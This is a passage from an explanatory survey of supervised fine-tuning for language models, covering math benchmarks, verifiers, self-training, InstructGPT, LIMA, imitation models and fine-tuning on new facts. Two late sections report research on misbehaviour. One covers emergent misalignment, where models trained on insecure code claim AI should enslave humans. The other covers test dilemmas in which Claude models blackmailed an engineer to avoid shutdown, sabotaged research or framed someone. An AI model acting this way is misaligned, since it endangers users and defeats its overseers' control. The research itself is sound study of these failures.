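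The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of written steps. The calculator only worked on calculations inside the written solutions, so a model without written steps presumably had no calculator either. Even so, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models trained without written reasoning did much worse or generalised poorly.

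### More epochs, fewer different answers

Cobbe and colleagues also trained the 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, measuring the share of problems it solved with a single answer and the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts. They sampled the 100 attempts at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more common. The single-answer score kept rising for most of the run, even though the loss on test problems soon got worse. The 100-attempt score peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

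In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a newer model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems with answers but no written steps, and tested it on 500 others. The table shows the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer.

| Epochs | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
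|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

The two scores can't move in opposite directions on a single problem. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which rises whenever p does. But they can do so over several problems. Suppose one model always solves problem A and never solves problem B, while another solves each with probability 0.1. The first model averages 50% however often it tries. The second averages 10% with one attempt, 52% with seven and more than 99.99% with a hundred.

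Fine-tuning for more epochs moves a model from the second kind towards the first. The loss rewards putting all the probability on the one answer in the data, and after several passes the model also becomes very confident on problems it has not seen. Chen and colleagues measured this confidence and found that it rose throughout training, while only a small share of the most confident answers were correct. Such a model mostly repeats its mistakes when it tries again. Easy problems did the most harm. By the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest level already lowered the chance of success over many attempts. (The paper also proposes a loss that limits confidence, one of several attempts to preserve diversity by changing the loss.)

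The high scores for thousands of attempts are partly due to luck, because many competition answers are small whole numbers that a model can guess. The loss of diversity still matters in practice because some methods, such as RL, need varied samples. Yu and colleagues cite studies that found earlier checkpoints to be better starting points for RL.

### Verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues used the varied samples of a briefly trained model to improve its results. They trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution is correct:

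1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems for only two epochs, before its answers become too similar.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in total, and label each one by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train the verifier on these labelled solutions for one epoch.

The verifier gives a probability v_t after every token of a solution. Its loss is the squared error against the label y, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the usual language-modelling loss:

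L = mean of (v_t − y)² + L_LM

To solve a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each did slightly better together than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues compared the gain to that from making the model 30 times larger. The verifier did not help when the training set was small, probably because it memorised the correct answers. OpenAI reported that its verifier system scored 55% on a test where a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

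The gain required more computation for every question. The computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so generating 100 solutions with the 6-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as generating one with the largest model, and scoring them about doubles this. Some of the gain also comes from sampling many answers, which helps even without a verifier. Yuan and colleagues later raised the score of a fine-tuned Llama-7B from 35.9% to 48.7% by taking the most common of 100 answers.

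The verifier's judgments were sometimes unreliable. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggested to the researchers that verifiers often relied on rough cues. The labels also counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number by faulty reasoning. As the system sampled more solutions per problem, the solve rate rose up to about 400 samples and then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Letting several top-rated solutions vote on the answer worked better than using only the highest-rated one. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, or about the top 30 of 3,200.

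### The MATH dataset and a larger forecast

Seven months before GSM8K, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported much lower scores on harder problems. MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 of them for training. Each problem has a full solution and one of five difficulty levels. Six university students each tried 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

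The team first trained the GPT-2 models in the table, but not the GPT-3 models, on AMPS, a collection of more than 5 million exercises it made using Khan Academy lessons and the Mathematica software.

| Model | Parameters | Method | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 5.4 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.4 |
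| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.9 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | fine-tuning | 5.6 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 3.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 5.2 |

From these results, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. The GPT-2 results provide little evidence for this estimate. A 15-fold increase in size added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 for each factor of ten, so the remaining 33 points would take 26 more factors of ten. The researchers presented the estimate as a sign that larger models alone would not solve MATH and that the field needed new algorithms.

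In the MATH paper's results table, the smallest GPT-2, after training on AMPS, did about as well as a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 130 times as many parameters. This was already evidence of another way to improve performance.

Written steps had a mixed effect on MATH. Training on full solutions as well as answers raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 from 6.3% to 6.9% when it gave its answer directly. When it wrote out a solution first, accuracy fell to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes led to more, as in exposure bias. Together with the GSM8K result, this suggests that writing out steps helps only once a model gets most of them right.

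### Better pretrained models

Less than two years after GSM8K appeared, prompted models were scoring above 80% on it. Yuan and colleagues list 80.7% for Google's PaLM 2 and 92.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was given only a few worked examples in the prompt, but OpenAI had included some GSM8K training data in its pretraining.

Better pretraining also improved the results of fine-tuning on the original data. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on the GSM8K training problems. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 35.9%, slightly higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Llama-2-70B reached 63.2%. A model's final pretraining loss predicted its score better than its parameter count did. The forecast for GSM8K had assumed that models would change only in size.

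### Training on a model's own correct solutions

Human-written solutions are expensive, but a program can easily check a final answer. *STaR: Self-Taught Reasoner* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses such checks to let a model produce its own training data. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the model writes a solution to every training problem, and the program keeps the solutions with the right answer. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on these solutions, have the improved model try all the problems again, and repeat until the results stop improving.

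Problems that the model never solves add nothing to the training data. For these problems, STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it, then removes the hint before training. Zelikman and colleagues called this rationalization.

The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) also notes, but choosing the data by reward makes the method close to RL with rewards of 0 and 1, where the gradient of the expected reward is

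∇J = E[ 1(answer is correct) · ∇ log p(solution, answer | problem) ]

Wrong solutions drop out of the average, just as they drop out of STaR's training set.

With GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, STaR scored 10.7% on GSM8K, against 5.8% for the same model trained to give answers only. Rationalization contributed 0.6 points of STaR's score. OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model reached 20.6%, about twice as high, with human-written solutions, although the two models differ in more than their training data. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR scored 72.5%, against 60.0% for training on answers only. The method needs a model that can already solve some problems, and GPT-2 was too weak for it to work even on addition.

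Yuan and colleagues trained models on both human solutions and model-generated ones, a method they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They fine-tuned a model on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and discarded those with a wrong answer or calculation. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations. They then went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the original data plus the new solutions. In a second version, they pooled solutions from all five models in the table.

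| Model | SFT (%) | RFT, own solutions (%) | Distinct solutions per problem | RFT, pooled solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 5.25 | 49.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 5.19 | 51.2 |
| Llama-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 5.26 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 5.29 | 55.3 |
| Llama-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 2.78 | 57.9 |

The number of distinct solutions mattered more than the number of correct ones. Llama-33B got 89 of its 100 attempts at each problem right on average, but these contained fewer than three distinct solutions. It had largely memorised the human solutions, so training on its own samples did not help. Training on solutions from the smaller models did improve it.

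RFT remains a common way to fine-tune models for mathematics. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) criticise it because it discards incorrect attempts. They report better results, especially on hard problems, from training on texts in which a wrong attempt is followed by a reflection and then a correct solution.

### Both forecasts overtaken by fine-tuning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, showed that plain SFT could take a small model past both thresholds. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new problems modelled on the training sets, check them and solve them step by step, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for three epochs. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 49.5% with 7,500 synthetic problems to 82.6% with 960,000. On MATH, it rose from 7.9% to 40.6% with 480,000.

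Cobbe and colleagues therefore overestimated the required model size by a factor of more than a million, but their estimate of at least 750,000 problems was close. The cross-entropy loss had not changed, so it alone can't explain the low scores of 2021. Weaker pretraining and a shortage of worked solutions explain much more. The new data contained reasoning from a much stronger model, so this result doesn't show that a million problems from GSM8K's human writers would have worked as well.

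Mathematical pretraining still helped with this much data. Llemma-7B, a model pretrained on mathematical text, reached 47.2% on MATH and 84.2% on GSM8K with the same method.

Li and colleagues argue that Llama-2-7B already had most of the ability it needed. After fine-tuning on only 7,500 problems, it solved 97.7% of GSM8K and 72.0% of MATH at least once in 256 attempts, though these figures again include lucky guesses. With more data, the 256-attempt scores levelled off while the single-answer scores kept rising, mainly because each step became more reliable. Training on many new problems raised single-answer accuracy without an obvious loss of coverage, unlike repeated epochs on a small dataset.

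Since then, developers have added RL and fine-tuning on long reasoning traces. Yu and colleagues describe SFT followed by RL as common practice since the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. GSM8K and MATH are now too easy to be useful for comparing the strongest models. In 2025, Sun and colleagues left out GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, because most reasoning models already scored at or near the maximum. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MATH-500 scores.

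## InstructGPT (2022): fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow written instructions. OpenAI first used SFT on answers that people had written, then RL based on people's rankings of the model's answers. Each fine-tuned copy of BERT or T5 usually did one task, which it had learned from known labels or reference texts. InstructGPT users could ask for a poem, a summary or a plan for a job interview, and most such requests have many good answers.

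GPT-3 already had many of the necessary abilities, but it tended to continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. In one example from OpenAI's paper, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

### FLAN and T0: existing tasks phrased as instructions

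In 2021, two groups tested whether training a model on many instructions would help it follow new ones. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets and sorted the datasets into 12 types of task. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on all but one type, then tested it on the type left out. Their model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. Training on the same tasks without the instructions worked much worse. Instruction tuning lowered scores on unseen tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it rarely helped when the task was already phrased as finishing a sentence. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did much the same with the 11-billion-parameter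 T5. Their model, T0, was about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3 and matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets from unseen types of task.

### Forty contractors and 12,725 prompts

FLAN and T0 reused datasets built for other purposes, whereas Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) paid people to write new answers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, choosing people who recognised sensitive content well and ranked answers much as the researchers did. The contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluation.

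The supervised training set has 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them because few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3. The other 1,430 came from customers who had tried an early version of InstructGPT. Some of the contractors' prompts combined an instruction with a few worked examples. The team made several training prompts from each of these by changing the examples, so the set has fewer distinct instructions than prompts. The answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

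Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of three sizes on these demonstrations for 16 epochs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Fine-tuning the largest, which has 175 billion parameters, took about 0.13% of the computation used to pretrain it.

### How the supervised model compared

For the RL stage, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and used its predictions as the reward.

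Contractors compared the models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They liked the models trained with RL most, then the SFT model, then GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and finally GPT-3 without one. The table gives the direct comparisons for models with 175 billion parameters.

| Model | Compared with | Share of comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, after RL | GPT-3 | 85 |
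| InstructGPT, after RL | GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71 |
| InstructGPT, after RL | SFT model | 73 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data | SFT model | 30 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data | SFT model | 27 |

The SFT model clearly beat the models trained on FLAN's and T0's data, even though those models had learned from about 70 times as many examples. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The demonstrations resembled the test prompts much more closely than the public datasets did, so the ranking might well have been different on a test made of the tasks in those datasets.

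The RL model's 73% win rate over the SFT model shows that people's rankings added a great deal to what the model learned from their demonstrations, but it does not isolate the effect of RL. The RL model benefited from the 33,000 ranked prompts, which affected the SFT model only through the choice of checkpoint. It also started from a different supervised model, trained for two epochs instead of 16 and with some pretraining text mixed in.

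### Why answers improved while the loss got worse

The SFT models began to overfit after one epoch, and their loss on held-out demonstrations rose from then on. Further training still improved both the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings, so Ouyang and colleagues chose the final SFT models by reward model score rather than loss.

A small example shows how a loss that credits only the reference answer can rise while the answers improve. Suppose a prompt has five equally good answers, and the contractor is equally likely to have written any of them. An early version of the model gives each a probability of 0.15 and spreads the remaining 0.25 over bad answers. Its expected loss is

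−log 0.15 ≈ 1.90

After more training, the model gives 0.96 to one of the good answers and 0.01 to each of the other four. Its expected loss is now

−(log 0.96 + 4 · log 0.01) / 5 ≈ 3.69

The loss has almost doubled, but the share of good answers has risen from 75% to 100%. A user who receives a single answer is better off with the later model. (The later model has also lost nearly all its variety, the same cost that repeated epochs had on GSM8K.)

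Cross-entropy can thus work well as a training loss without being a good guide to when to stop training. On GSM8K, a program could measure quality by checking the final number, but someone has to judge a letter or a travel plan, and the reliability of the results depends on that person's judgment.

### LIMA: 1,000 examples

If pretraining supplies most of the ability, a very small set of demonstrations might be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without RL. They took 750 examples from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, selecting for quality and variety. They wrote another 200 themselves in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of instruction tasks.

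Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer equal or better (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43 |
| Claude (April 2023) | 46 |
| Bard, Google's chatbot | 58 |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL | 65 |

These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

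Tests with a 7-billion-parameter model suggested why so few examples could be enough. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised ChatGPT's average rating of the model's answers by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no visible difference. The full LIMA model, which had trained only on single questions and answers, failed in 15 of 42 turns of conversation. A new version trained with 30 added conversations failed in 1 of 46.

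Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". They also found that LIMA's answers improved as its loss on held-out text rose, so they picked the checkpoint by reading answers to 50 prompts.

The evidence for the hypothesis mostly shows how much people liked the answers. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and those who did had been in contact with those who wrote training examples. LIMA was also less dependable than a commercial product. It gave safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but when a user proposed drugging a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested a medicine and described the forms it comes in.

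### Imitating ChatGPT: style and ability

In the same month, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how far such ratings can mislead. Developers had begun to fine-tune open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported quality nearly equal to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in this way, using conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

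On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the fine-tuned models did no better than the original models and sometimes did worse. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. The targeted data were 6,000 similar short questions and answers generated by ChatGPT.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Targeted questions |
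|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The imitation model did, however, copy ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model 81%. Two answers from ChatGPT agreed 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, but everything it wrote about the method was wrong.

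Some of the decline on Natural Questions may be an effect of style. The test counts only exact matches with a reference answer, so a model trained to chat can lose points for giving a correct answer in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect such a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The targeted data may have helped by teaching the model to give short answers. But style can't explain why the broad data brought no gain in coding or problem solving, and larger base models did improve steadily on these tests.

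LIMA's results are consistent with this. Both papers conclude that ability comes mainly from pretraining, but the imitation experiment makes LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 much less impressive, because crowd workers can easily miss errors that are stated confidently. Neither result shows that SFT can teach only style, since the imitation models improved where the training data closely matched the test, and Llama-2-7B improved greatly on GSM8K when trained on Li and colleagues' larger sets of synthetic solutions.

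### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also change a model's behaviour far outside the dataset's subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe this effect, which they first reported in February 2025 and call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

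Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to find out what in the data caused this effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The target text was the same with or without that request, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. They suggest that the important factor is the intent the examples imply, since an assistant appears malicious when it secretly gives a user dangerous code but not when it supplies the code for a lesson.

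As with the shortcuts in MNLI, the loss does not distinguish between learning only to write insecure code and learning to act like a malicious assistant generally.

Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice instead of code, at rates of up to 40%, and Betley and colleagues found it in a pretrained model that had never had assistant training. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and stronger when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The questions were chosen to bring out the behaviour, so the 20% rate does not estimate how often it would occur in everyday use. Most of the datasets were at least partly synthetic, so it is unclear how often ordinary human mistakes would have the same effect.

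### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied the opposite problem of making good behaviour carry over. Its earlier tests placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of preventing this.

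The main comparison used SFT on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three test dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data for SFT | Tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3 |
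| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

Every example in the second row's data showed the model refusing to misbehave in a situation very like the test, yet the rate fell by only a third. For the third row, the researchers gave the model an instruction about ethics and openness when it wrote its answers, then removed the instruction before training. These answers explained why the action would be wrong. Like the control experiments with insecure code, this result suggests that the reasons expressed or implied in the data affect what a model learns from the same action.

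In the last row's examples, the user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice, so they look quite unlike the test. Changing who has the dilemma did little on its own. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training.

A low score on the test dilemmas did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in an older version of these audits, despite training on far less data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test can hide a problem without solving it. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on synthetic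 dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

*Teaching Claude Why* also reports results from methods other than SFT on demonstrations. Some experiments trained models to predict the text of documents about the constitution and of stories about well-behaved AIs, much as in pretraining, before a round of general SFT. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Others used RL, and misbehaviour fell faster when the training situations were more varied. The gains from the documents and from good SFT data lasted through later RL. The experiments used only Claude models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and the researchers do not fully know why the methods work.

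### SFT in the training of models in 2026

SFT is still usually the first stage after pretraining, but the datasets are now much larger. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, describes an SFT set of 9.01 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens, about 700 times as many examples as InstructGPT's and 59,000 times as many tokens as LIMA's. SFT is the first of the recipe's eight stages, followed by RL on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then training as an agent that uses tools, and finally RL from human feedback.

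Much of this growth reflects SFT's wider purpose. Mathematics and agentic programming supply only 18.8% of the examples in *Rufus-Air* but 49.1% of the training tokens, because their examples contain long reasoning traces or many steps of work. *Rufus-Air* describes SFT as bringing out much of the model's ability and setting the level from which RL starts, though researchers disagree about how much it helps reasoning. Larger datasets also need less repetition. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports the best results after about 1.5 epochs, whereas InstructGPT's supervised models trained for 16.

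Contractors are no longer the main source of answers in some of these recipes. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a training set drawn mostly from the open Nemotron datasets, plus other collected and synthetic data. For tasks that involve tools, its developers trained a preliminary model and looked for the decisions where its failed attempts tended to go wrong. They then generated similar situations with corrected actions and added them to the final model's data. This gives the model practice where errors are likely, which ordinary demonstrations may not cover. The developers of Solar Open, another open model, also reuse successful attempts from early RL runs as SFT data, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).

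SFT can also come after RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers ran RL first, tested for remaining weaknesses, and then corrected them with SFT. For the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, this last round used 330 billion tokens.

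## Fine-tuning on unfamiliar data: new facts, false answers and lost skills

Training examples often contain facts a model did not learn in pretraining. Several researchers, including Gudibande and colleagues, suspected that fine-tuning on such facts teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on short factual questions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Their model learned new facts slowly, and once it had learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the training data, such as programming. Researchers disagree about how much of that damage comes from SFT itself and how much from too high a learning rate.

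### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. Their questions were built from Wikidata, a public database, and covered facts such as where a person was born or who founded a company. The model had to answer without access to any documents.

To find out what the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same type of question. For each prompt they collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples, so every question got 170 answers. These answers placed each fact in one of four categories:

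| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | right with every prompt | – | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | right with some prompts | – | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
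| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Unknown label seems reliable, because no fine-tuned model in the main comparison answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues used real facts instead of invented ones because a made-up birthplace for a famous person would contradict what the model learned in pretraining rather than add something new.

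### New facts are slow to learn and harmful once learned

They then built training sets of 6,142 examples each, with the share of Unknown facts ranging from none to all. They trained the model on each set for 50 epochs, by which point it answered every training question correctly. The test questions came from the same 12 types but shared no people, places or other entities with the training questions. Fine-tuning therefore could not supply the test answers, so a lower test score meant the model was making worse use of facts learned in pretraining.

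The model learned the known facts much faster than the Unknown ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy fell as the model learned the rest, and it fell further when the training set contained more Unknown facts.

A simple formula describes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

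It accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy across training sets and epochs. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them should cost 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points. For that mixture, accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% after 50 epochs. (This isn't an independent check, since the same runs helped to fit the formula.)

Training on one category at a time gave the clearest results. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

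| Training examples | All questions, best epoch | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, best epoch | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the model had answered the HighlyKnown questions correctly with every prompt. After memorising 6,142 unrelated new facts, it got only 55.8% of them right.

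The MaybeKnown facts made the best training examples. Compared with HighlyKnown facts, which the model knew best, they raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered it on other questions. This complicates LIMA's hypothesis that fine-tuning teaches only style and format. All these training sets had the same format, yet the choice of facts changed how much of its knowledge the model could use.

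### Why new facts lead to errors about old ones

Gekhman and colleagues think that Unknown examples train the model to state answers its existing knowledge doesn't support, and that it then does the same on other questions. The effect did appear on seven types of question that were absent from the training data, though it was less than half as strong. For example, training on Unknown examples about where places are located could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company.

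The experiment does not show the habit directly, because the test counts an error whether the model has lost an old fact or still stores it but fails to produce it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings by other researchers that point to different mechanisms. In one, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way their training data had answered unfamiliar examples, which fits the idea of a habit. In the other, names a model had just learned as answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, so the model may simply be giving the new answers to other questions. Both mechanisms could operate at once.

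### Early stopping, filtering and "I don't know"

Stopping at the best epoch avoided most of the harm. At that point, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference, because the model had barely begun to learn them. After 50 epochs, it made a large difference, and models trained only on known examples declined very little. Filtering may be the safer choice for a dataset that mixes many tasks, since each task may have a different best stopping point. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also matched their instruction data to what the model knew from pretraining.

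Another remedy kept the Unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". When half the training set was Unknown, the model at its best epoch answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is 36% of all test questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong with the original labels. Longer training did little damage this time, as after 50 epochs the model answered slightly fewer questions with the same accuracy.

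These results come from a single model and answers of a few words. Filtering long answers would be harder, because one answer can contain many facts. The learning rate does not seem to explain the findings, since rates ten times higher and ten times lower gave similar results.

### Training examples that models fail to learn

Early stopping is meant to leave many new facts unlearned, but Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* that SFT often leaves examples unlearned unintentionally. They fine-tuned models until the training loss levelled off, then tested them on the same training data. On average over ten datasets, the models had not learned 15.3% of the examples.

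Most of the training answers were free text, which is hard to grade, so the researchers turned each example into a multiple-choice question with the original answer as the correct option and plausible wrong answers as the others. They ran each question five times and counted an example as unlearned if the model was right in fewer than 20% of the runs, that is, in none of them.

This test is strict in that a model guessing at random among four options would miss all five times on only 24% of the questions. Most unlearned examples are therefore probably ones where the model consistently prefers a wrong option. But the change of format is a weakness, because a model might write out the trained answer and still fail to pick it from a list. Unlearned examples may also still be learnable, as PaLM 2-S eventually memorised all of its Unknown facts.

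Xue and colleagues proposed five causes and tried a remedy for each:

| Cause | Remedy | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks background knowledge | continue pretraining on relevant documents, then repeat SFT | 9.4 to 14.1 |
| Pretraining left the model confident in a wrong answer | the same, with documents on the disputed facts | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Training examples contradict one another | remove the wrong ones and put the rest in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
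| Later training data overwrite earlier data | shuffle the data and repeat subsets whose accuracy falls | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Rare or complex patterns get too little training | add epochs while the validation loss improves | 1.8 to 1.9 |

To address missing knowledge, the researchers extracted the facts behind the examples the model had not learned and checked which of those facts the original model could not produce. They retrieved about 20 documents for each unknown entity and mixed them with four times as much general text. Extra epochs of SFT on the original data helped only slightly, which is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' view that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining.

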